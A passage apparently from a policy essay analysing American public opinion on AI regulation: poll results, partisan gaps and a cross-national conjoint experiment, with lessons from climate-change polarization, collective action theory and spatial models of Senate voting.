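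Other groups mention the danger in the question. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Of those asked, 63% said yes and 17% said no. The examples remind respondents of the worst uses just before they answer, and even someone who thinks such uses are very unlikely could agree that they are possible. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that such systems would do significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition accounts for much of the result, since "proper" safeguards are by definition the ones that prevent harm.

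These flaws affect the direction of the results less than one might expect. Quinnipiac, which has no campaign to promote, also used the word "guardrails" and got a higher figure than AIPI did. Verasight used the blunter word "regulated", and only 9% of its respondents wanted minimal regulation. Advocacy groups can also write balanced questions. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, AIPI (2026) paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each. This better tests whether support would survive a campaign in which opponents raise those objections.

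A poll from a slanted sponsor can also provide a useful comparison if it asks about two subjects in the same way. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters, Democrats and Republicans differed by 9 points on what worried them more about regulating AI, and by 34 points on the matching question about regulating business in general. Any slant in the group's phrasing is likely to affect both questions, so it can't easily explain why the parties were much closer on AI.

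### An experiment in seven countries

Ordinary poll questions have trouble showing which parts of a policy people support. Someone who likes a proposal for a government agency to enforce safety rules may like the agency or the safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) uses a conjoint experiment to separate the two, asking people to choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. Over thousands of choices, the researchers can compare how often people pick proposals with and without each feature.

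The experiment ran in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 adults in each country and 14,239 in all. Quotas matched each sample to the national population by age, gender and education. Each proposal had three features:

- its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI
- either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules
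- the rules would apply either nationally or internationally

These features make eight possible proposals. Each person read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, then compared nine pairs of proposals, three for each area.

People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap somewhat understates the preference, because in 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. When the purposes differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. This preference is clear but much weaker than in the Fox News poll in May, where American voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. The method probably explains part of the difference. In a conjoint experiment, people have to weigh several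 features at once, and careless answers pull every result toward 50%.

The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government rules, Brazilians slightly preferred rules by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules, but in the two countries that lead in AI, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Even the preference for safety was too weak in China to be statistically significant. American and Chinese negotiators would therefore find little public demand for a treaty at home, even though people in most other countries would welcome one.

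Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to rate every proposal from 1 to 7. On average, even the less popular features got ratings above the midpoint of 4, so people who would prefer a government safety rule don't usually reject an industry rule. This is encouraging for anyone seeking a compromise, but nobody in the experiment had to accept a higher price or a Chinese lead in exchange for safety. It therefore measures people's priorities better than their willingness to make such trade-offs.

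People's beliefs about AI were the strongest predictor of a preference for safety. Those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally put more weight on safety. Left-right ideology made no clear difference to what people chose. The researchers measured ideology with questions on economic equality, public ownership and the role of government, so American Democrats and Republicans could still differ, because they also take cues from their parties.

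### Elites, age and gender

In the conjoint experiment, which covered seven countries, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else did, but favored government rules over industry rules more strongly. These elites want the government in charge but are readier to let it promote innovation, so they don't simply want more or less regulation than the public does. Lundgren and Tallberg describe this comparison as exploratory. Members of Congress resemble these elites more than they resemble the average voter, but the survey can't show what legislators think.

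Young Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older Americans but less insistent on regulating it. Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30 are more concerned about the speed of AI than those 60 or older. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 or older. But in the May Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 or older, and the young were also less likely to put the public interest before innovation (66% against 88%). Young people may expect less help from the government. Verasight found them more likely than older people to assign responsibility for AI safety to companies. The youngest and oldest groups gave similar answers on whether the government has done too little. In the Annenberg survey, 74% of the youngest group and 70% of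 the oldest thought so, and people aged 30 to 49 were lowest at 64%.

Women are more skeptical of AI than men. In Verasight's survey, 44% of women and 54% of men thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and 45% of women and 57% of men expected it to improve their daily lives. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between gender and support for regulation, but they compared men and women who saw equal risk in AI. If women support regulation more because they see more risk, this comparison would not show it.

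### How divided is the public?

The table compares the parties on eight views. The samples and wording differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | Balara |
| Government should regulate AI significantly | 65% | 54% | Verasight |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | International Business Times |
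| Government has done too little to regulate AI (summer) | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | Ortutay and Sanders |
| AI development should pause | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | The Express Tribune |
| The country should limit data center construction | 69% | 43% | 商傳媒 |
| America should coordinate AI rules with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | Balara |

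Most Democrats and most Republicans want more regulation of AI and want it to protect the public. They also agree on protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Majorities of both parties almost certainly support independent safety standards too. Only 14% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll did not support them, so even if all of them were Republicans, most Republicans would still be in favor, as long as Republicans make up more than 28% of adults.

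The parties take opposite sides on working with other countries. Both parties' voters lean toward a pause, but by different margins. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued building by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by only 44% to 40% (Landymore 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The parties are divided over data centers nationally, but much less so over those built locally. Only 43% of Republicans would limit construction in general, but 54% opposed new data centers in their own area in Annenberg's summer survey.

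People disagree about who should regulate AI, within parties as well as between them. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% the states, while a third weren't sure. This is weak evidence for either side in the dispute over preemption, and respondents weren't asked whether federal law should cancel state laws. When Verasight asked voters who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 43% named companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. Quinnipiac found that three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the companies' leaders, so voters who named companies may mean that companies should have to fix the dangers they create, rather than that they should write the rules.

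Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI. Annenberg's researchers asked whether Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation. It was still 65 points, only one point smaller than the gap on prescription drug prices. Voters who agree about AI rules can apparently disagree sharply about which politician should make them.

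Most Americans agree that AI should be regulated, but they are divided on whether to pause development or risk the lead over China. Most voters in both parties would agree with a senator who voted for independent safety testing. But if only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, she could vote against it and lose very few votes.

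## How a technological risk becomes a partisan issue

Opinion on AI could still split by party, as opinion on climate change did. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told the polling firm Gallup that global warming was due more to human pollution than to natural changes. In March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* This is polarization, in which groups move toward opposing views and a person's group becomes a better predictor of their view.

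Many political scientists explain polarization by elite cues, which are signals from a party leader or other trusted figure that people use to form an opinion. Few voters have time to study climate models or AI safety tests, so they reasonably rely on someone they trust. Voters begin to divide when party leaders take opposing positions and news reports of the conflict show which position belongs to which party. People then adopt their own side's view and distrust messengers from the other. Once voters have divided, a politician who compromises risks losing their support, so party leaders remain divided too.

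Events also influence political leaders. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that lawmakers adapted their agenda on climate change to news stories and outside events.

American conservatives are often skeptical of both evolution and climate change, but these doubts seem to have different sources. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' climate skepticism but had no influence on their views of evolution. This suggests that their doubts about climate change come largely from the cues of politicians and commentators rather than from a general distrust of science.

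### A united Senate

Republicans and Democrats in Congress once agreed on what climate policy to reject. On 25 July 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The votes came from 54 Republicans and 41 Democrats, according to ProPublica. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Kyoto Anniversary* summarizes the resolution as advising against signing any agreement with mandatory limits on American emissions if it set none for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The institute opposed Kyoto and admires the vote.

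The resolution wasn't binding, but it showed negotiators how narrow a range of agreements the Senate would ratify. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits only for developed countries, and President Bill Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. Party division can't explain that failure. The senators' first condition was that America would not restrain itself while its competitors carried on, and politicians now give the same reason for not slowing down AI.

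### How voters moved apart

*The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) analyzed ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who believed the effects of global warming had already begun, with Gallup's 2026 figures added.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
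| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| 2009 | 68% | 32% | 36 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

Democrats became more convinced first, between 2004 and 2007. Republican belief then fell by about 15 points in two years. The recession that began in late 2007 can't easily explain this drop. It may have made everyone less willing to think about the environment, but belief hardly fell among Democrats. Republicans were at almost the same level in 2026 as in 2010, so the gap grew after 2010 because Democrats became more convinced.

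The gap between the parties was wider among college graduates. Over the whole decade, 79% of Democrats with a college degree thought global warming had begun, compared with 59% of those without one. Among Republicans, the figures were 45% and 40%. Of the Republicans who said they understood global warming very well, 37% thought it had begun, compared with 44% of other Republicans.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, tested whether scientific ignorance causes the division over climate change. They asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answer basic science questions and solve mathematical word problems. They also measured people's values. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect established authority and dislike interference with individual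 choices, rated the risk 3.15 on average, while "egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and more collective action, rated it 7.4.

Ignorance does not explain the disagreement, since better-informed people were neither more worried nor less divided. Concern was very slightly lower among people who knew more science (a correlation of −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one) and among those who were better with numbers (−0.09). On a score combining both skills, concern rose with ability among egalitarian communitarians (0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the most capable people. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power.

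Kahan and colleagues explain divided opinion about climate change by cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about a risk that fit the values of one's own group. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can affect how that person gets on with friends and colleagues. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about warming may be shunned at work. It makes sense for him to agree with the people around him, yet everyone would be better off if people judged the evidence on its merits. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the risk-perception commons", which is another collective action problem.

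The study is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the division itself. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern within the group. The researchers also surveyed people only once, so they couldn't observe anyone distorting evidence to fit in. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that the same pattern would appear if people sincerely wanted the truth but trusted different sources. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) offers some support for this view. It compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people seem to divide by party only as they acquire information and become familiar with cues from political elites. A well-informed Republican may simply have heard more from Republican leaders. Under either explanation, more facts from a source people distrust are unlikely to help much.

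### The wrong messenger

People may also react against the other party's leaders. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014. They used automated analysis of news coverage to measure how often party leaders sent signals about climate change. Skepticism moved with those signals, and signals from Democrats mattered most, even for Republican voters. Merkley and Stecula conclude that many Republicans became skeptical in a backlash against Democrats who championed the issue.

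Trends over time can't prove that Democratic speeches caused Republican skepticism, because something else, such as a proposed law, might have caused both. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans. The experiment is better evidence of causation, but they recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers are not representative of the country.

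Republican leaders also played an active part, which the backlash theory can obscure. McCright and Dunlap describe how these leaders attacked mainstream climate science after the party won Congress in 1994, and promoted the few scientists who disputed it. In 2007, Republican voters could hear the former Democratic vice president Al Gore warning about the climate and the Republican senator James Inhofe dismissing the problem. Both men gave a loyal Republican reason to doubt the problem, so their effects are hard to separate in polls.

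If the backlash theory is right, prominent members of one party can hurt the cause of AI regulation by publicly supporting it. A Democratic senator who makes AI safety her signature issue might win over Democrats but lose Republicans, and a bill that needs 60 votes may then be less likely to pass than if she had said nothing.

### When compromise became expensive

In June 2009 the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its sponsors. It aimed to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*, neither chamber had passed such a measure before.

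The House passed the climate bill by 219 votes to 212. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* lists 211 Democrats and eight Republicans in favor, and 168 Republicans and 44 Democrats against. The bill would have failed without the eight Republicans. Party was already the best predictor of a member's vote, but not the only one. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* reported that the Democratic opponents largely reflected the concerns of farming areas and of coal-reliant Southern and Midwestern states, and that the eight Republicans came mainly from coastal states.

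The Senate didn't vote on a matching bill in 2009. In July 2010, Democrats and their allies held 59 Senate seats, and Democratic leaders gave up on an emissions cap because they couldn't find 60 votes. Waxman-Markey lapsed at the end of that Congress. If senators in each party had divided in the same proportions as House members, the bill would have had about 51 votes, a majority but nine short of 60.

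Republicans soon had a stronger reason to withhold the missing votes. McCright and Dunlap note that with the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, skepticism about climate change became a litmus test for Republican candidates in the 2010 election. A Republican who negotiated with Democrats now risked a primary challenge.

Congress has never passed a national cap on emissions. In 2022 it subsidized clean energy on a large scale through a law that no Republican voted for, and a Republican Congress cut many of those subsidies in 2025. The Trump administration has also withdrawn from international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions and fuel efficiency standards, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will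 Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that some of the policies reversed in Trump's second term were older than the Biden administration. Rules made by one party can work while it holds power, but a company planning a power plant that will run for 40 years can't rely on them.

### Industry or public opinion?

The rival explanation is that companies with a lot to lose blocked climate laws, and that public opinion mattered little. McCright and Dunlap provide much of the evidence for it. From the early 1990s, fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks, some funded by oil and coal money, worked to discredit climate science. American reporters who wanted to present both sides gave contrarian scientists more attention than their scientific standing justified.

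The order of events supports this explanation. The Senate rejected Kyoto's terms four years before the 2001 poll, which still found a gap of only 11 points. In 2009, Democrats concerned about coal and farming voted against their own party. Even now, policy doesn't closely follow what Republican voters want. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans support American participation in international efforts on climate change, yet a Republican administration has withdrawn from the agreements. It risks little by doing so, since only 6% of Republicans told Gallup they worry a great deal about global warming.

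The growth of the party gap on climate change doesn't closely track industry pressure. After 1997 many fossil fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science and began to advertise their concern for the environment, yet the gap nearly quadrupled in the following decade. This suggests that the party conflict no longer depended on the companies that had helped to start it. It doesn't clear the industry of responsibility, because conservative think tanks continued the attacks without those companies and industry lobbying picked up again under President Barack Obama.

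The split over global warming may also be tied to a broader polarization of American politics, a connection Antonio and Brulle (2011) stress in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, a reply to McCright and Dunlap. They quote Rand Paul, then a new Republican senator from Kentucky, who called international cooperation on the climate "anti-American and anti-freedom". People who see the issue that way will not change their minds because a coal company changes its position.

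These explanations can all be partly right, because companies can influence party leaders, who then influence voters. This influence probably works better when voters don't know about it. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison) reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party's endorsement significantly less when they learned that lobbyists or campaign donors had shaped its position. Economic interests probably explain the early failures on climate better than divided voters do. Polarization better explains why Republicans found it so hard to return to the issue after 2010 and why policy now swings with each change of president.

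### How far AI has gone down this path

The parties are much closer on AI than on climate change. Pew Research Center found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans think the federal government is doing too little about climate change, a gap of 56 points. In the summer of 2026, Annenberg asked a similar question about regulating AI and found a gap of 22 points.

For a time, the partisan gap on regulating AI shrank. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials of counties, cities and townships before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. The share of officials who expected AI's overall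 effect by 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican officials expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what to do. On climate, the parties disagree about whether the problem has begun. The difference is hopeful because people who see the same danger can bargain over the remedy. But the second survey took place before Trump's return to office, when local officials may have heard little about AI from national leaders.

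More recent figures show some partisan sorting, especially in views of the companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also became more popular with Republicans relative to Democrats. Still, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans, so the newspaper's claim that Democrats now have almost no favorable view of AI companies goes too far.

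Anthropic's score differed by only one point between the parties. The Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Elite cues would explain why Republicans favor Anthropic's competitors but like Anthropic no more than Democrats do. However, the poll first included Anthropic in 2026, so it can't show whether the dispute changed the company's score.

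Trust in the government to regulate AI is also becoming partisan. In a 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had some or a lot of trust in the United States to regulate AI well. Democrats are more supportive of regulation but less confident in the current government to carry it out. This gap in trust could easily reverse under a Democratic president.

AI could also divide the parties the way climate change does, because data centers use a great deal of electricity. In Gallup's March poll, 46% of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, slightly more than the 44% who worried that much about climate change. UPI (2026) reports that Democrats worried more than Republicans about every environmental problem on the list. A bill that combined safety tests for frontier models with limits on data center emissions might please more Democrats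 while giving Republicans a familiar reason to oppose it. A policy's name can also make it partisan. McConnell (2022), in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, ran a survey experiment with 1,203 residents of the rural West to test whether the name "Green New Deal", which is strongly associated with Democrats, affects support for the policies themselves.

### Republicans who break the pattern

Climate policy had few prominent Republican champions after 2010, whereas AI regulation has many. In 2025, Congress dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's main budget bill. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the revolt against the moratorium among supporters of MAGA, Trump's political movement. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon fought it from the start. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill without knowing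 that it included the moratorium, which she then opposed. Senator Rand Paul opposed it too, as did Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, who wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other governors.

Their reasons came from conservative politics, so a Republican can support AI rules without relying on Democrats' arguments. Greene objected that the ban violated states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to keep a new law that protects children. Some religious conservatives object to building a mind greater than a human one, which Joe Allen, a writer who works with Bannon, calls one of "the most blasphemous endeavors".

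Republicans who compromised faced a backlash for siding with the industry. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas on a weaker version of the ban that would last five years and include some exemptions. The deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to her office. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban altogether, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

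The Senate's 99–1 vote on AI resembles its 95–0 vote on Byrd-Hagel. Both times, senators of both parties joined to stop something without having to agree on a rule of their own. The party gap among voters on climate grew much wider in the years after Byrd-Hagel, so the 99–1 vote doesn't guarantee lasting agreement on AI.

Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians for "social proof", and that Republican voters are getting conflicting signals on AI because Trump presents technology executives as allies while others warn against them. Trump's later talk of a hoax hasn't united his party behind him. The signals may become clearer once Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 and their leaders sponsor the main bills. On Merkley and Stecula's account, Republican voters would be most likely to turn against regulation at that point. Hawley and other Republican critics would then be especially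 valuable as sponsors.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call such people "surprising validators", because their support for a position carries weight when their side usually opposes it. They become rarer as people sort into camps whose members agree on everything. Bristow and colleagues worry about the quarrel Tran describes between people who fear catastrophe and people concerned about present harms, which has nothing to do with party. When the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies but thought the letter distracted from harm already happening.

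The Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (October 2025) argues that "accelerationists", who want faster AI development, and "safetyists" increasingly define themselves by opposing each other, which makes compromise impossible. That is too gloomy, since California's compromise on S.B. 53 had become law only weeks earlier. A division between these camps would also be less damaging in Congress than one between the parties, as long as each camp has members in both parties.

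### Would leaders want a divided public?

Leaders might cause division by accident, but they might also gain from it. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) explores this possibility in a purely theoretical model, in which a ruling elite needs the support of at least half the public to enact a policy. The elite can change people's minds, but large shifts in opinion take disproportionately more resources than small ones. It also doesn't know which policy it will want next year.

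Suppose that shifting opinion by *x* percentage points costs *x*², and getting the right policy is worth 500. The elite wants a policy that 70% of the public already supports, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite next year. If it waits, reversing course would mean shifting opinion by 20 points at a cost of 400, so the expected cost is 200. If it instead lowers support to 60% now, it pays 100 and then another 100 if it has to reverse, for an expected cost of 150. The elite is better off weakening support for a policy it currently wants, because the majority is cheaper to change when the public is closer to evenly divided. Kunievsky expects AI to make persuasion cheaper, which in the model moves the public toward an even split faster.

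The result changes when two rival elites alternate in power. An evenly divided public is then easy for the rival to win over too, so each side has a reason to build a majority that the other can't easily overturn. Easier persuasion can make the public either more or less divided, depending on where opinion starts and how much each elite fears the other. Kunievsky measures polarization by how evenly the public is split, whether or not the split follows party lines. By that measure, a country in which 90% of one party and 10% of an equally large rival party want AI rules is no more polarized than one in which half of each party does.

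## Why majority support can fail to become law

A bill can fail even if most people in both parties want it. Each opponent may have far more at stake than each supporter, and so more reason to organize. Supporters may also disagree about how strict the law should be. Because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, a few senators who support regulation can block a bill by holding out for one they think is better.

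### Many small winners and a few large losers

Suppose a safety rule would be worth $10 to each of 200 million American adults and would cost five AI firms $300 million each. The public would gain $2 billion and the firms would lose $1.5 billion, so the country would be $500 million better off. But an adult who spends an afternoon campaigning for the rule gives up time worth more than $10, and the rule would almost certainly pass or fail without her. A firm that can cut the rule's chances by ten percentage points saves $30 million on average, so it would spend $20 million on lobbyists even if the other four firms spent nothing.

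Even high stakes can give an adult little personal incentive to act. Someone who values the rule at $1 million because it might save her life gains only $1 on average from an effort that has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome.

The economist Mancur Olson famously argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is quite small or something forces them to act or rewards them for it. Unions have sometimes made membership a condition of a job, and AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, attracts members with discounts. Supporters of AI safety rules have no obvious equivalent, and they can't limit the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe to paying members.

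Taken literally, Olson's claim is too strong. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis", yet people do give money and time to causes that would get by without them. Looking only at the average member's incentives also misses that a larger group has more resources and more people who might contribute, and a campaign needs only enough of them to get started. In *Paradox of Group Size*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver notes that Black Americans and women have built much larger movements than Armenian Americans or paraplegics have. If one in 10,000 of 200 million adults cared enough about AI to work for a safety rule, those 20,000 activists could run a serious campaign even with all the other adults free riding.

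### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning to all policies by asking whether the benefits and the costs each fall on a few people or on many. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), the basic idea came from a 1964 essay by Theodore Lowi. The table gives the four combinations, with examples from a Stanford teaching page, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

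| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (river and harbor projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

In client politics, a small group gets a benefit while everyone else pays too little to notice. Interest-group politics sets one organized group against another, and majoritarian politics depends mostly on whether the public thinks a policy is worth its cost. A safety rule for frontier AI falls under entrepreneurial politics, where a few firms pay and everyone benefits. Olson's reasoning implies that such rules should rarely pass, yet the United States has many, including those on clean air, car safety and drug safety.

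Wilson argued that a political entrepreneur can act for people who haven't organized. The entrepreneur, often a politician, journalist or campaigner, works on a neglected cause and gets fame, votes or influence in return. That reward is concentrated even though the public's benefit is not, so the entrepreneur doesn't face Olson's problem. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, for example, the lawyer Ralph Nader accused carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologize at a Senate hearing. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966 without a dissenting vote.

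A scandal makes the entrepreneur's work easier. In 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver was struggling to pass a strong drug safety bill when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress toughened the bill and passed it unanimously within months. A paper from Ifri, a French research institute, describes how entrepreneurs use the mass media to reach the general public, appealing to common-sense ideas of right and wrong rather than to expert research. It quotes the political scientist E.E. Schattschneider's view that "every change in the scope of conflict has a bias". Publicity may therefore cause a firm to lose an argument it would have won in committee.

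Entrepreneurs can lose their advantage once a law has passed, because reporters move on while the firms still deal with the regulator every week. Some economists concluded that industries generally capture the agencies that regulate them, but Wilson doubted it. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test such theories.

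People's beliefs about a rule's costs and benefits matter as much as the actual costs and benefits. If voters think a safety rule would cost only OpenAI and its rivals, a policy entrepreneur can present the fight as the public against a few rich companies. If they think it would give China the lead in AI, they will see a cost to the whole country, and the politics become majoritarian. The companies therefore have good reason to talk more about China than about their own profits, whether or not they sincerely fear that China will take the lead.

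### How a popular bill can miss 60 votes

Even without lobbyists, a bill can fail because its supporters want different things. Political scientists usually analyze this with a spatial model, which places every policy and every legislator on a line. In the standard version, which Kirkland and Slapin (2017) describe in *Ideology and Strategic Party Disloyalty in the US House of Representatives*, a legislator votes for either the bill or the status quo, whichever is closer to what she wants.

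Suppose the line measures how strict AI rules are, from 0 to 10. The status quo is at 1, since existing law and voluntary promises do a little, and a new bill is at 4.

| Senators | Strictness they want | Distance from status quo | Distance from bill | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 | No |
| 40 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| 30 | 9 | 8 | 5 | Yes |

The bill passes easily with 70 votes. But if 11 of the strictest senators vote against it because it is too weak, it gets 59 and fails. The 41 senators who block it have opposite aims, and only 30 of them get roughly what they wanted. The other 11 end up with a policy 8 points from their ideal instead of one 5 points away.

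The strict senators also have a collective action problem among themselves. The bill passes even if ten of them vote no, so each can vote no, tell voters that she refused to compromise, and still get the law if enough of her colleagues vote yes. If more than ten do this, the bill fails.

Holding out can also be a way to bargain. The 40 moderates want 4 and dislike the status quo by 3 points, so they would support anything between 1 and 7. Strict senators who threaten to defeat the bill at 4 might get one at 6, which would also have 70 votes. They could not get 8 from this Senate, because the moderates would rather keep the status quo. To pass a bill at 8, at least 30 moderates would have to change their minds or lose their seats to stricter candidates.

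### When it pays to wait

A strict senator who expects such a change might reasonably reject the bill at 4. Suppose her ideal is 9 and her loss is the distance between that ideal and the law. Accepting the bill gives her a loss of 5. If she helps block it, Congress later passes a bill at 8 with probability *p*, which gives her a loss of 1. Otherwise the status quo remains and her loss is 8. Delay also adds a loss *c* for whatever goes wrong in the meantime.

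Her expected loss from waiting is *p* + 8(1 − *p*) + *c*, or 8 − 7*p* + *c*. Waiting is better if this is below 5, which requires *p* > (3 + *c*)/7. If delay does no harm (*c* = 0), she should wait when the chance of a strict law is above 43%. If delay is as bad as having a law 2 points further from her ideal (*c* = 2), the chance must be above 71%. If *c* is 4 or more, she should accept the bill even if she is certain that the strict one will come.

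People who think a catastrophe could come soon have a high *c*, which makes some of them especially keen on compromise. Others in the alarmed camp think a disaster short of catastrophe will shock Congress into action, which raises their *p*. Still others think a mild law would do almost nothing about the danger. If a senator considers a law at 4 no better than the status quo, accepting the bill means a loss of 8 instead of 5, and waiting is better whenever *p* is above *c*/7. Even if *c* is 2, she should hold out if she sees a 30% chance of a strict law.

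Two people who are equally afraid of AI can disagree about a bill because one expects a less serious accident to come before an irreversible one and the other doesn't. Someone who fears that the first serious accident will be irreversible shouldn't count on a law that could pass only after an accident. People who worry mainly about present harms, such as fraud or dangerous chatbots, have another reason to accept a compromise early, because people are already being harmed while legislation is delayed.

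A senator in the dismissive camp who wants 0 loses 4 if the mild bill passes. If he blocks it, he loses 8 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 7*p* on average. He should therefore accept the mild bill if *p* is above 43%, the same threshold above which a strict senator prefers to wait. If neither side loses anything from delay and both agree on the chance of a strict law, one side will prefer the mild bill only when the other prefers to wait.

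A deal is easier to reach when delay mainly hurts the strict side. If *c*, the harm from delay, is 2 for the strict senator and 0 for her opponent, both should accept the mild bill when *p* is between 43% and 71%. Too much optimism can still prevent a deal. If the strict senator is 80% sure that public fear will bring a tough law, and her opponent is 80% sure that the fear will pass, each will prefer to wait.

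### Today's deal as tomorrow's status quo

The calculation so far assumes that accepting the mild bill rules out the strict one. If a mild law doesn't change the chance of a strict one, waiting is never better, because the senator can have the mild law now and the same chance of a strict one later. The argument for holding out therefore depends on a mild law making a strict one less likely. Gilmour gives this as one of the reasons politicians turn down compromises in *Strategic Disagreement*.

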